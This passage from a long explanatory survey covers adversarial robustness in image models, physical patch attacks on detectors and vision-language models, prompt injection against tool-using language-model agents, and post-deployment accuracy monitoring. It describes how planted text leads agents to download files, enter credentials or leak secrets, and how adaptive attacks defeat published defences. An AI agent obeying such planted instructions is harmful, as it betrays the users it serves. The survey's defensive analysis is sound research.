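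This fits with the other two explanations. Near-linearity describes how small changes add up, fragile features explain why training makes models sensitive to them, and the noise result shows how close the resulting errors must be. The link has exceptions, such as a digit-reading network that resisted small adversarial changes but did no better on noisy images. The theorem also applies only to distances from the noisy copies, and the evidence for clean images comes from the experiments.

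Salvatore and colleagues have since proposed a geometric explanation. Starting from random noise, they generated images that a network assigned to a category with over 90% confidence, then estimated how many dimensions the set of images filled. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of the category. A set that fills nearly all the dimensions passes close to every image, so a photograph of a dog is always near an image the network would classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, and only a simplified mathematical model supports a causal link.

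### Adversarial training

The standard defence puts the attack inside the training procedure. With θ for the model's parameters, adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: average over training examples of [maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Developers alternate between searching for a damaging change to each image, using the current parameters, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. They have to restart the search after every adjustment because the old changes may no longer work, so training takes several times more computation.

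In the worst case, the linear model's score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The score of a model with a single weight of 10 on one reliable input would fall by only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Adversarial training therefore favors the second model. Training on random noise does not, because random changes of 0.01 would typically move either model's score by about 0.1.

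In Crawford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 94.1% to 87.8%. If all errors are equally harmful, this tradeoff is worthwhile when attackers alter more than about 9% of inputs, since 6.3 / (6.3 + 60.9) = 0.09. The threshold is lower if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

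Removing fragile features from the training pictures has made models only partly robust. Ilyas and colleagues built such a dataset with the help of an adversarially trained model, and ordinary training on it produced some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, robust accuracy rose from 3.7% to 42.2% at 3/255, but at 8/255 it was only 2.0%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone don't make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues found instead that the gap arose because the model had learned fragile features again from the cleaned pictures. This can happen because a picture doesn't determine which features a model will extract from it.

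### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 models on RobustBench with models that had no adversarial training. In July 2026, the most robust model on each of the four lists had these scores:

| Test | Limit on the change | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
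| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean norm of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 per colour value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The leading models of early 2021 had a robust accuracy of around 65% on the first of these tests, so the field gained about 10 percentage points in three years. All four leaders date from 2024, and RobustBench listed nothing newer. Stronger models may exist outside the leaderboard.

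The last column overstates how much accuracy models lose by being robust, because the most accurate models often have newer designs. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean limit to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a related design because Bunzel had no published score for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

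Adversarial training can reduce accuracy more on merely unusual images than on ordinary ones. In Ford and colleagues' 2019 tests, it helped with blur and noise but lowered accuracy on very low-contrast pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. A camera operator who expects fog more often than attacks could therefore end up with a worse model.

### Randomised smoothing and the certified radius

Robust accuracy measured with attacks can fall when someone invents a better attack. Certified robustness instead relies on a proof that no change within some limit can alter the model's answer. The best-known certification method for large networks, randomised smoothing, makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common answer.

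*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where p_A is the probability of the most common answer across noisy copies, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, there is a slightly weaker but simpler form, which *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also gives:

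R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 0.5 and 90% of copies agreeing, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof works because an attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the move separates the copies that get the original answer from the rest. A move of length r then reduces the share that get the original answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. The noise formula uses the same geometry, since 1 − p_A is the share of noisy copies that get a different answer.

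The guarantee has several limits. p_A is estimated from a finite sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies agree, the 3/n formula gives a lower bound of only about 99.7% for p_A, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is then at most about 1.4. More noise extends the radius only if the classifier still recognises the noisier images. The classifier also has to run many times for each answer. The proof shows only that the answer is stable, so the answer may still be wrong.

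A Euclidean radius also gives little protection when an attacker can change every pixel. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 3/255 to every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture, but less than half of 1/255 in a photograph with 150,528 values. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, along with a series of negative results about the method.

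### Patches worn by people

Attackers can rarely alter every pixel in a camera's image, but they can bring a printed patch into its view. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested such patches on six object detectors and five vision-language models small enough to run on a robot or in a car. Each model had to draw a box around the one person in a picture.

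Liang and colleagues used full access to each model's parameters to design a square pattern that suppressed the model's output. They placed the pattern, about the size of a shirt print, over the middle of the person, leaving the head and limbs visible. They tested it on 331 new pictures from the collections used to design it, and on 999 street scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded by cameras on moving cars.

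Any patch hides part of the body, so the researchers first tried a plain grey one and kept only the pictures in which the model still found the person. The conditional attack success rate is the share of those pictures on which the designed pattern made the model fail. A model failed if it drew no box, or if no box overlapped the true one by at least half of the area that the two covered together. The table shows six of the eleven models, with all figures in percent:

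| Model | Familiar pictures: all failures | No box | Misplaced box | Waymo scenes: all failures | No box | Misplaced box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | 78.3 | 72.8 | 5.5 | 86.1 | 81.5 | 4.6 |
| GDINO-Tiny (detector with text queries) | 63.6 | 49.4 | 14.2 | 62.1 | 8.8 | 53.3 |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 57.7 | 56.7 | 1.0 | 35.4 | 4.6 | 30.8 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B (vision-language) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
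| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 20.1 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 (vision-language) | 9.2 | 0.7 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 9.6 |

The type of failure depended largely on the output format, and neither family was clearly safer. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B start each box with a special marker. The patch made that marker unlikely, so these two models usually drew no box on familiar pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B writes coordinates as ordinary text and always produced a box, so the patch could only make it misplace the box.

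Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous, because the software that plans a robot's or car's movements receives a normal-looking answer and acts on it. Sometimes the box surrounds the patch itself, which can distort estimates of distance as well as position. Suppose a person's box is three times as tall as it is wide, and a square patch is half as wide as that box. The patch is then one sixth as tall, so software that judges distance from box height would place the person six times too far away.

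A missing box is easier to notice, but only if there is some reason to expect a person. A robot that has just been told to follow someone can stop when it gets no box. A car scanning the road also correctly gets no box when the street is empty, so it may drive on unless another sensor or an earlier frame showed the pedestrian.

On the Waymo scenes, InternVL3-2B's misplaced boxes rose from 1.0% to 30.8%, even though its overall failure rate fell by 22 points. A system designed to stop when no box appears would have caught nearly all of the model's failures on familiar pictures but few of them on these scenes. GDINO-Tiny also shifted toward misplaced boxes, with almost no change in its overall failure rate, while YOLO11s still failed mostly by drawing no box. The InternVL3-2B result is the least certain of the three, because the model found only 27.6% of the street pedestrians even without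 a patch, and only 305 of the 999 scenes passed the grey-patch check.

The rates also depend on how the user words the request. With the same patch and pictures, MiniCPM-V 4.6 failed 9.2% of the time when asked to "locate" the person and 42.7% when asked to "identify" the person and give the box. Its ranking as the most robust model on familiar pictures therefore depends partly on the prompt.

Liang and colleagues added all the patches to the pictures digitally. They simulated rotation and changes in brightness but did not print or photograph any patches, so folds in the cloth and poor lighting might reduce the success rates. Attackers without access to the model's parameters would probably do worse too.

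### Attackers who can make larger changes

Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes tiny. They can wear a patch, cover a sign, look for unaltered inputs that already fail or, with a language model, write hostile instructions into the input. The usual limits on pixel changes also match human perception poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change colour values along edges by far more than 8 steps, yet few people would notice.

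The restricted test is useful because it sets a measurable minimum. A tiny change doesn't alter the correct label, so nobody has to judge whether a picture still shows a dog, and different models can be tested at the same limit. An attacker allowed to make larger changes to the same pixels can also make the small ones, so robust accuracy can't rise as the limit grows. The robust accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained model fell from 61.6% at 8/255 to 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255. A model that scores poorly on the restricted test is therefore unsuitable for use against stronger attackers of this kind, but one that scores well may still be unsafe.

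The argument covers only attackers who can edit the whole image, such as someone uploading a file to a content filter. A person wearing a patterned shirt has full control over a few pixels but none over the rest, so the RobustBench scores are weak evidence of how well a model resists that kind of attack. Measuring that resistance requires tests with patches, as in Liang and colleagues' study.

Ford and colleagues suggest an easier check to run alongside these tests. If a model makes errors on images with random noise or other ordinary corruption, an attacker can send it such images, so the model is insecure. They examined several published defences that had later failed against better attacks, and none had improved accuracy on noisy images. Measuring that accuracy requires only labelled images and a random-number generator, and it would have exposed the weakness of those defences before anyone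 designed a new attack.

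## How hostile text misleads language-model agents

An attacker can mislead a language model with ordinary sentences. The risk is greatest for agents, because they can use tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment system. An agent reads the user's task, then repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next action. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

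### Instructions and data in one stream

The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of any web page or email all reach the model as one sequence of text. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers dealt with it by fixing the structure of the command before adding the user's text, which works because a database language has a grammar that separates commands from data.

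English grammar doesn't reliably distinguish instructions to the model from information it should process. "Please forward the invoice to accounts" is a command if the user writes it, but only information if it appears in an email that the user wants summarised. The model has to infer which it is from context. Developers can mark where outside text begins and ends, or train the model to give that text less authority, but neither method reliably separates commands from information.

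In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and refusing is often the right response. In an indirect prompt injection, the user has a legitimate task and the hostile text comes from elsewhere, so an agent that refuses everything has also failed. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, therefore measure three things:

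- Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which it completes the user's task.
- Benign utility is the share of ordinary runs in which it completes the user's task.

An agent can complete both tasks in the same run, so the user may get good work and notice nothing wrong.

Ordinary task accuracy barely reflects an agent's vulnerability to prompt injection, because few normal emails contain an injection. An agent could handle 97% of its emails correctly and still obey every injection it receives, and a single injection could cause it to make a payment or leak a file. As with robust accuracy in image classifiers, the relevant measure is performance on the inputs an attacker would choose.

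### Fixed and adaptive attacks

An attack success rate measures how often a particular set of attacks works on a particular model. Researchers write the attacks for a fixed test before they know the defence, whereas in an adaptive test the attacker revises the attack after seeing how the defended agent responds.

He et al. compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with seven published defences. For each defence, they took the most successful attack of each kind. Averaged across defences, fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and adaptive attacks 41.8%. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

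Some of the 20-point gap may come from the choice of cases. The fixed rate covers 420 cases. Adaptive attacks are expensive to run, so the adaptive rate covers only 40, which the researchers call a vulnerable subset. With so few cases, each successful attack moves a defence's score by 2.5 points. The clearer warning is that defences with low rates on the fixed attacks, including some of the best, had rates as high as 50% on the adaptive ones.

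RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, trains the model to reason at each step about whether its next action follows from the user's task. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against the other. (These averages match 7 and 9 successes in 240 runs, the total if each attack was tried on 40 cases.) That is a good result, but earlier defences also looked good, and Narisetty and colleagues recount that in 2025 adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences.

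In November, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Their agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, another small open model, on mock copies of ten websites. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded the attacker's file, typed into a fake sign-in page or granted a permission before the defence raised an alarm. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise a page. The researchers then tested the page in three fresh runs.

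One kind of agent received the page's list of buttons and links along with a screenshot, and the other received only the screenshot. The table shows attack success rates in percent for four of the defences:

| Defence | Page and screenshot, fixed | Page and screenshot, adaptive | Screenshot only, fixed | Screenshot only, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | not tested | 92.0 | not tested |
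| SnapGuard (screenshot detector) | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction (checks each action against the task) | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| ICD (worked examples in the prompt) | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |
| WARD-2B (page classifier) | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| Average of all defences tested | 81.4 | 92.0 | 78.2 | 91.9 |

Most of the defences had already failed on the fixed attacks, so adaptation contributed less to the averages of about 92% than it might seem. It made the most difference to the few defences that had worked. SnapGuard had looked by far the best, but this was partly accidental, because nearly all its alarms came from a check on how visually complex the screenshot was, and plain borders triggered that check.

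The measured attack success rate also depends on which fixed attacks are used and what counts as success. Several of the same defences cut the rate to nearly 0% against attacks from an older benchmark, which stated their harmful purpose openly. With SnapGuard on and fixed attacks, the screenshot-only agent reached the attacker's landing page in 76.7% of the runs that had one, but never interacted with it.

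Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell to 0%, but the retrained detector wrongly flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one agent and 76.7% for the other. The 0% was also measured on the kind of page the detector had trained on, and an attacker who adapted to the new detector might do better.

Leading commercial models would probably resist more of these attacks than an 8-billion-parameter model does, but an attacker may not need access to the target model. Pages that the researchers tuned against Qwen3-VL-8B also worked unchanged against two other open models, succeeding 84% to 95% of the time, averaged over defences.

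### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the agent resists 99% of attacks even though an attacker who tries 100 times would probably succeed.

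Real attempts are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, under adaptive attacks in coding tasks:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because some tasks are harder to attack than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune to attack, and on the other half 2% of attempts succeed. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each task the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of tasks, compared with 63% if every task had the same 1% rate. Further attempts add little because most of the remaining tasks are immune.

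Attackers can also learn. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had an automated attacker try to extract three secrets from a model's instructions, with ten attacks per round. Against each defence that eventually failed, the attacker got almost nothing for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then nearly everything in a single round. A test that stopped after 25 rounds would have missed all of these failures.

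The success of attacks on different users is also correlated. If 10,000 customers use the same agent, text that misleads it for one customer will probably mislead it for many others, so there may be a small chance of a very large loss even when the average success rate is low.

### Checks outside the model

Deep and colleagues tested defences that relied on the model's own judgement, including warnings in its instructions, markers around the user's text and a stated order of priority. On their own, these failed after 49 to 277 rounds, or about 490 to 2,770 attacks. Screening the user's input with fixed patterns and a second model lasted only 39 rounds. An output filter, ordinary software that blocks any response containing text from the hidden instructions, let no leaks through in 15,000 attacks.

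The count of zero leaks is weaker evidence for the filter than it seems. The test counted a leak only if the response contained a secret, the bot's name or a run of the instructions word for word, and the filter blocked responses by nearly the same rule, so a filter that worked as written could hardly fail. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss secrets that the model rewords, encodes or spells out letter by letter. They also tested only direct attacks by a user, not hostile text in web pages or emails.

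Not every defence based on the model failed. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but no complete secret leaked in this test. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single complete secret scored 0.30.

For agents, the more useful outside check is a permission rule, which limits what the agent can do whatever the model has read. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks the name and details of each tool call against a list of rules. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and they averaged three repeats:

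| | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's task completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one on average, which is only weak evidence that permission rules resist adaptation. The researchers tried a single hand-written attack template, and they suspect that adapting it to Progent made it less persuasive to the agent. The zeros for office tasks also reflect the agent's own behaviour, since the model tended to answer read-only questions and ignore injected instructions even without a defence. Only the banking and Slack tasks therefore tested Progent.

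With Progent, the agent completed about 40% fewer of its users' tasks and needed roughly 15 times as many model calls, because Progent uses a language model to write and update its rules. CaMeL, a stricter design that tracks where each piece of data came from, seems to reduce task completion less. Narisetty and colleagues cite its developers' finding that an agent solved 77% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it, and that no injections of the kinds CaMeL was built to stop succeeded.

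Outside checks also have limits that better engineering won't easily remove. A rule that allows an agent to send email can let harmful emails through along with proper ones. Rules about actions don't prevent harm from the text itself, such as a misleading summary. Some tasks also require the agent to act on outside content, such as reading an email and adding any meeting to the user's calendar. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve the action, but people tire of approving actions and can make mistakes, as Waymo's remote worker did about the school bus.

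Both studies involve companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Swept AI, which co-wrote the output-filter study, offers security testing, and LaunchSafe, which ran the Progent test, builds tools based on outside checks. Large developers have also adopted the idea. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* describes a Lockdown Mode that can limit or switch off risky features such as web browsing. Switching off a feature prevents hostile text from using it to leak data, but the user can no longer use it either.

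### Injection figures in system cards

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. The main figures from 2026 come from quite different tests:

| Model or card | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Gray Swan attacks on coding, tool use and computer use | 15 | On | 8.5% |
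| GPT-5.6 Sol, same card | Same attacks | 15 | Not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | Unclear | 0.41% |
| Anthropic's February card | One of several agent settings | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Same | Same | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Same | Same | 200 | On | 57.1% |

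These figures cannot be used to rank the companies. Astra's 8.5% and the 57.1% in Anthropic's February card come from tests with different numbers of attempts (15 and 200), different sets of attacks, and models released seven months apart. Even one developer's figures vary widely with the test, from 0.21% to 8.5% for Astra.

The comparison between Astra and Sol is sounder, because both faced the same 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra had its safeguards on and does not state whether Sol did, so the safeguards may account for some of the improvement. The attacks are also a fixed set from contests earlier in 2026, and an attacker who adapted to Astra would probably succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

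OpenAI's own test shows a much larger improvement, from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, a factor of 18. If attempts were independent, the Gray Swan results would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a factor of 3.5. One likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to both train and test its models, so Astra had been trained on attacks like those in the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in actual use.

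The February figures, which VentureBeat reported, are more informative than a single success rate because they show the effects of safeguards and repeated attempts separately. Safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts by about 21 percentage points, but attackers still succeeded more than half the time.

The 0.41% figure for Mythos 5 comes from a marketing firm's summary of the system card (Digital Applied, 2026), which lists 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The percentage could be the share of individual attempts that succeed, in which case an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. It could also be the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, which would make the model far more secure.

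Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark and was broadly comparable to two earlier models on agent safety. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, objects that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the card disclosed this inconspicuously under a reassuring headline. Both accounts can be right, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. Anthropic has since replaced Mythos 5 twice, most recently on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the June figures do not describe its newest models.

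Google's published evidence is older. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its models against injected instructions. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. This result supports testing with adaptive attacks, but it is a count of cases rather than a success rate, so it cannot be compared with OpenAI's or Anthropic's figures.

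## How accuracy is measured after release

A deployed model usually receives inputs without labels, the correct answers needed to count its errors. Its operator has to pay for labels, wait for them, or estimate accuracy from other evidence.

### Late and missing labels

Many labels become available only after a delay. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives the examples of fraud, which a bank may confirm only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and loan default, which a lender may see only months after its decision. If a loan model got worse in January, the defaults that reveal it might not appear until autumn.

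Monitoring is much easier when labels arrive quickly. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose MedLog, a standard record of each use of a medical model, including its inputs, its output and any later outcome. They tried it at four sites, including Mount Sinai in New York, where the model predicted whether patients would miss their appointments, so the label arrived within a day of the last prediction. Across 2.9 million records, the model had an AUC of 0.646, which fell by up to 0.084 in severe weather. It predicted that 31.7% of patients with evening appointments would miss them, but 58.5% did. These appointments made up 0.07% of the records, so a random check of 400 predictions would probably have included none of them.

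Some labels never arrive because the outcome can be observed only for certain decisions. A lender, for example, sees repayment only on loans it made. Suppose a model approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 300 of those approved default. Its accuracy on approvals is 95%. If a rejection counts as correct when the applicant would have defaulted, accuracy over all 10,000 could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, depending on how many of the 4,000 rejected applicants would have defaulted. If 30% of them would have, overall accuracy is 69%.

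The lender can find out by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If it made 200 such loans and 60 defaulted, it would estimate overall accuracy at 69%, plus or minus 2.5 points, at the cost of the 60 bad loans. (A low figure need not be a fault, since a lender may have good reason to turn down people with a 30% risk of default.)

Selective labels can also hide a fault before release. An intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, one of the MedLog sites, used BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Circulatory failure was defined partly by high lactate in the blood, and an earlier evaluation had left out times with no lactate or blood-pressure measurement. The Bern logs included patients who had not had a recent lactate test. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when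 the last test was under 2 hours old and 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to treat a lack of recent tests as a sign of health, and the evaluation had excluded the cases most likely to reveal this.

### Audit samples

In an audit, the operator draws a random sample of live cases and has people label them. If they find 12 errors in 400 cases:

accuracy = 388 / 400 = 97%

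margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 400) = 1.7 points either way

The audit is much less precise for a slice of the cases. If one age group makes up 5% of the cases, the sample will contain about 20 people from it. One error among them gives 95% accuracy, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 75% to 99.9%. Even with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate from the 3/n formula is about 15%. To get the margin for this age group down to 1.7 points at 97% accuracy, the auditors would need 400 of its cases, which would require a random sample of about 8,000.

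It is cheaper to sample the slice more heavily and correct for that afterwards. Suppose the auditors label 200 cases from the age group and find 40 errors, and label 200 from everyone else and find 4. Accuracy is then 80% in the age group, plus or minus 5.5 points, and 98% elsewhere. Weighting by each group's share of the traffic gives

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 98% = 97.1%

with a margin of about 1.9 points. Simply pooling the 400 cases would give 89%, which is wrong because the age group makes up half of the sample but only a twentieth of the traffic.

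The margin of error covers only chance variation in which cases are sampled. If reviewers mislabel 2% of cases in a yes-or-no task, independently of the model's errors, a model that is 97% accurate will score about 95.1%. Reviewers who see the model's answer first may be inclined to accept it, which raises the score. Noori and colleagues also warn against logging only cases that look risky. This saves storage but favours problems people already recognise, so a slow decline in accuracy on ordinary cases may go unnoticed.

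A large number of records can also make an audit look more precise than it is. The Bern logs held 223,840 records from only 212 patients, because BEACON made a new prediction every five minutes. Two predictions five minutes apart for the same patient are nearly the same test, so Noori and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling patients instead of records. Results for smaller groups of patients were still noisy. Over the whole pilot, the AUC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. In one 18-day period the gap reached 0.311, and a statistic for tracking it briefly crossed its warning threshold. The researchers attributed the spike to the small number of patients in each period.

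### Delayed outcomes, user corrections and shadow tests

An operator who waits for outcomes gets labels without paying reviewers, but the cases that finish first are not typical. A three-year loan made six months ago has a final outcome only if the borrower has already defaulted or repaid early. *Counterfactual Model Testing* reduces this bias in its loan data by drawing test batches only from the first 24 months of the evaluation period.

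People may also act on a prediction and change the outcome. If a doctor responds to a correct warning and prevents the emergency, the warning looks like a false alarm. Alarms may also prompt extra tests. In Bern, 74% of patients had a lactate test in the four hours after a BEACON alarm for circulatory failure, compared with 60% in similar periods without one. High lactate is part of the definition of circulatory failure, so extra tests could reveal failures that would otherwise go unrecorded and make the model look more accurate after its alarms than at other times. Noori and colleagues caution that the alarms may not have caused the extra tests, because doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves.

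User corrections are quick and easy to collect, but they record what users believed at the time. At a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, a model used signals from a wearable sensor to warn that a patient's tetanus was becoming severe. For one patient, the researchers compared a study clinician's feedback on the alerts with the later course of the disease. The clinician had confirmed 8 alerts. The clinician had dismissed or marked as uncertain another 5 that came within the six hours before the patient reached the most severe grade. A further 24 came more than six hours from that change and counted as false alarms. The model was therefore right in 8 of 37 alerts when judged by the clinician's feedback and in 13 when judged by the outcome.

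Ignored alerts are even harder to interpret, because they may still be correct. Clinicians ignored alerts more often in patients with the most severe tetanus, possibly because the danger was already obvious. The system also created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. Its log contained none of the cases the model had missed, so it could be used to estimate precision but not sensitivity.

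In a shadow test, the model runs on live inputs but nobody sees its output. The Bern team briefly ran BEACON this way before doctors received its alerts. A shadow test prevents the model from influencing its own labels, but it cannot show how the model performs once people respond to it. In Bern, for example, any lactate test that an alert prompts becomes an input to later predictions. A shadow test also cannot give a lender repayment records for people whom a new loan model would approve but the current model rejects.

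### Drift alarms on inputs

Inputs are available immediately, so many operators monitor them instead of accuracy. A drift alarm compares recent inputs with a reference set and goes off when the difference passes a threshold. *Counterfactual Model Testing* notes that practitioners rely on such measures even though they correlate only weakly with lost performance.

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients will need hospital care within a year, so that nurses can follow up those at highest risk. In mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a shift in one input, the patient's last measured level of the blood enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. Staff traced the shift to a laboratory test kit that Clalit had introduced in March. The shift was gradual, presumably because a patient's last value changes only when they are tested again.

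Noori and colleagues then simulated the effect on the predictions. After 18 months, the risk score would have been off by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than a full point for about 1%. For most patients this is very little, although a similar change in a more important input could have mattered more. Although the alarm did not show whether accuracy had fallen, it identified a fault that Clalit could correct. It did so well before March 2024, the earliest that a full year of outcomes would have been available for anyone tested with the new kit.

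Monitoring many inputs also produces false alarms by chance. If a system tests 48 independent inputs, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 91% chance of at least one alarm in each round when nothing has changed.

In November 2026, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues measured how well drift alarms pick out harmful changes (*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*). Their model estimates how a radio channel distorts the signal between a phone and a base station. They simulated ten kinds of channel at 13 levels of background noise, and set every alarm to go off in 5% of time windows under baseline conditions. They classed a window as harmful if the model's error was at least 1.5 times the baseline, and benign if it was at most 1.2 times.

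| Monitor | Harmful windows with an alarm | Benign windows with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated error | 82% | 9% |
| Drift in the network's internal values | 58% | 34% |
| Drift in the inputs | 38% | 31% |

The input alarm went off in 43% of windows on one channel where the model did better than at baseline, but in only 13% on another where its error had risen severely. If 10% of windows are harmful and the rest are benign, only about 12% of input alarms would be correct, so an alarm would give an operator almost no new information. About half of the error monitor's alarms would be correct.

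More data did not help the drift alarms. When Darabi and colleagues averaged over five windows, the error monitor improved, flagging 96% of harmful windows and 8% of benign ones. But the share of benign windows flagged rose to 53% for the input-drift alarm and 60% for the alarm on drift in the model's internal values. The inputs in those windows had changed, so the extra data only made a harmless change easier to detect.

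Phones regularly transmit signals that the base station already knows, which gives the error monitor a source of labels without manual annotation. Most applications lack such a source. The monitor hides a quarter of these signals from the model, has the model reconstruct them from the rest, and compares the result with what the base station received, after allowing for noise.

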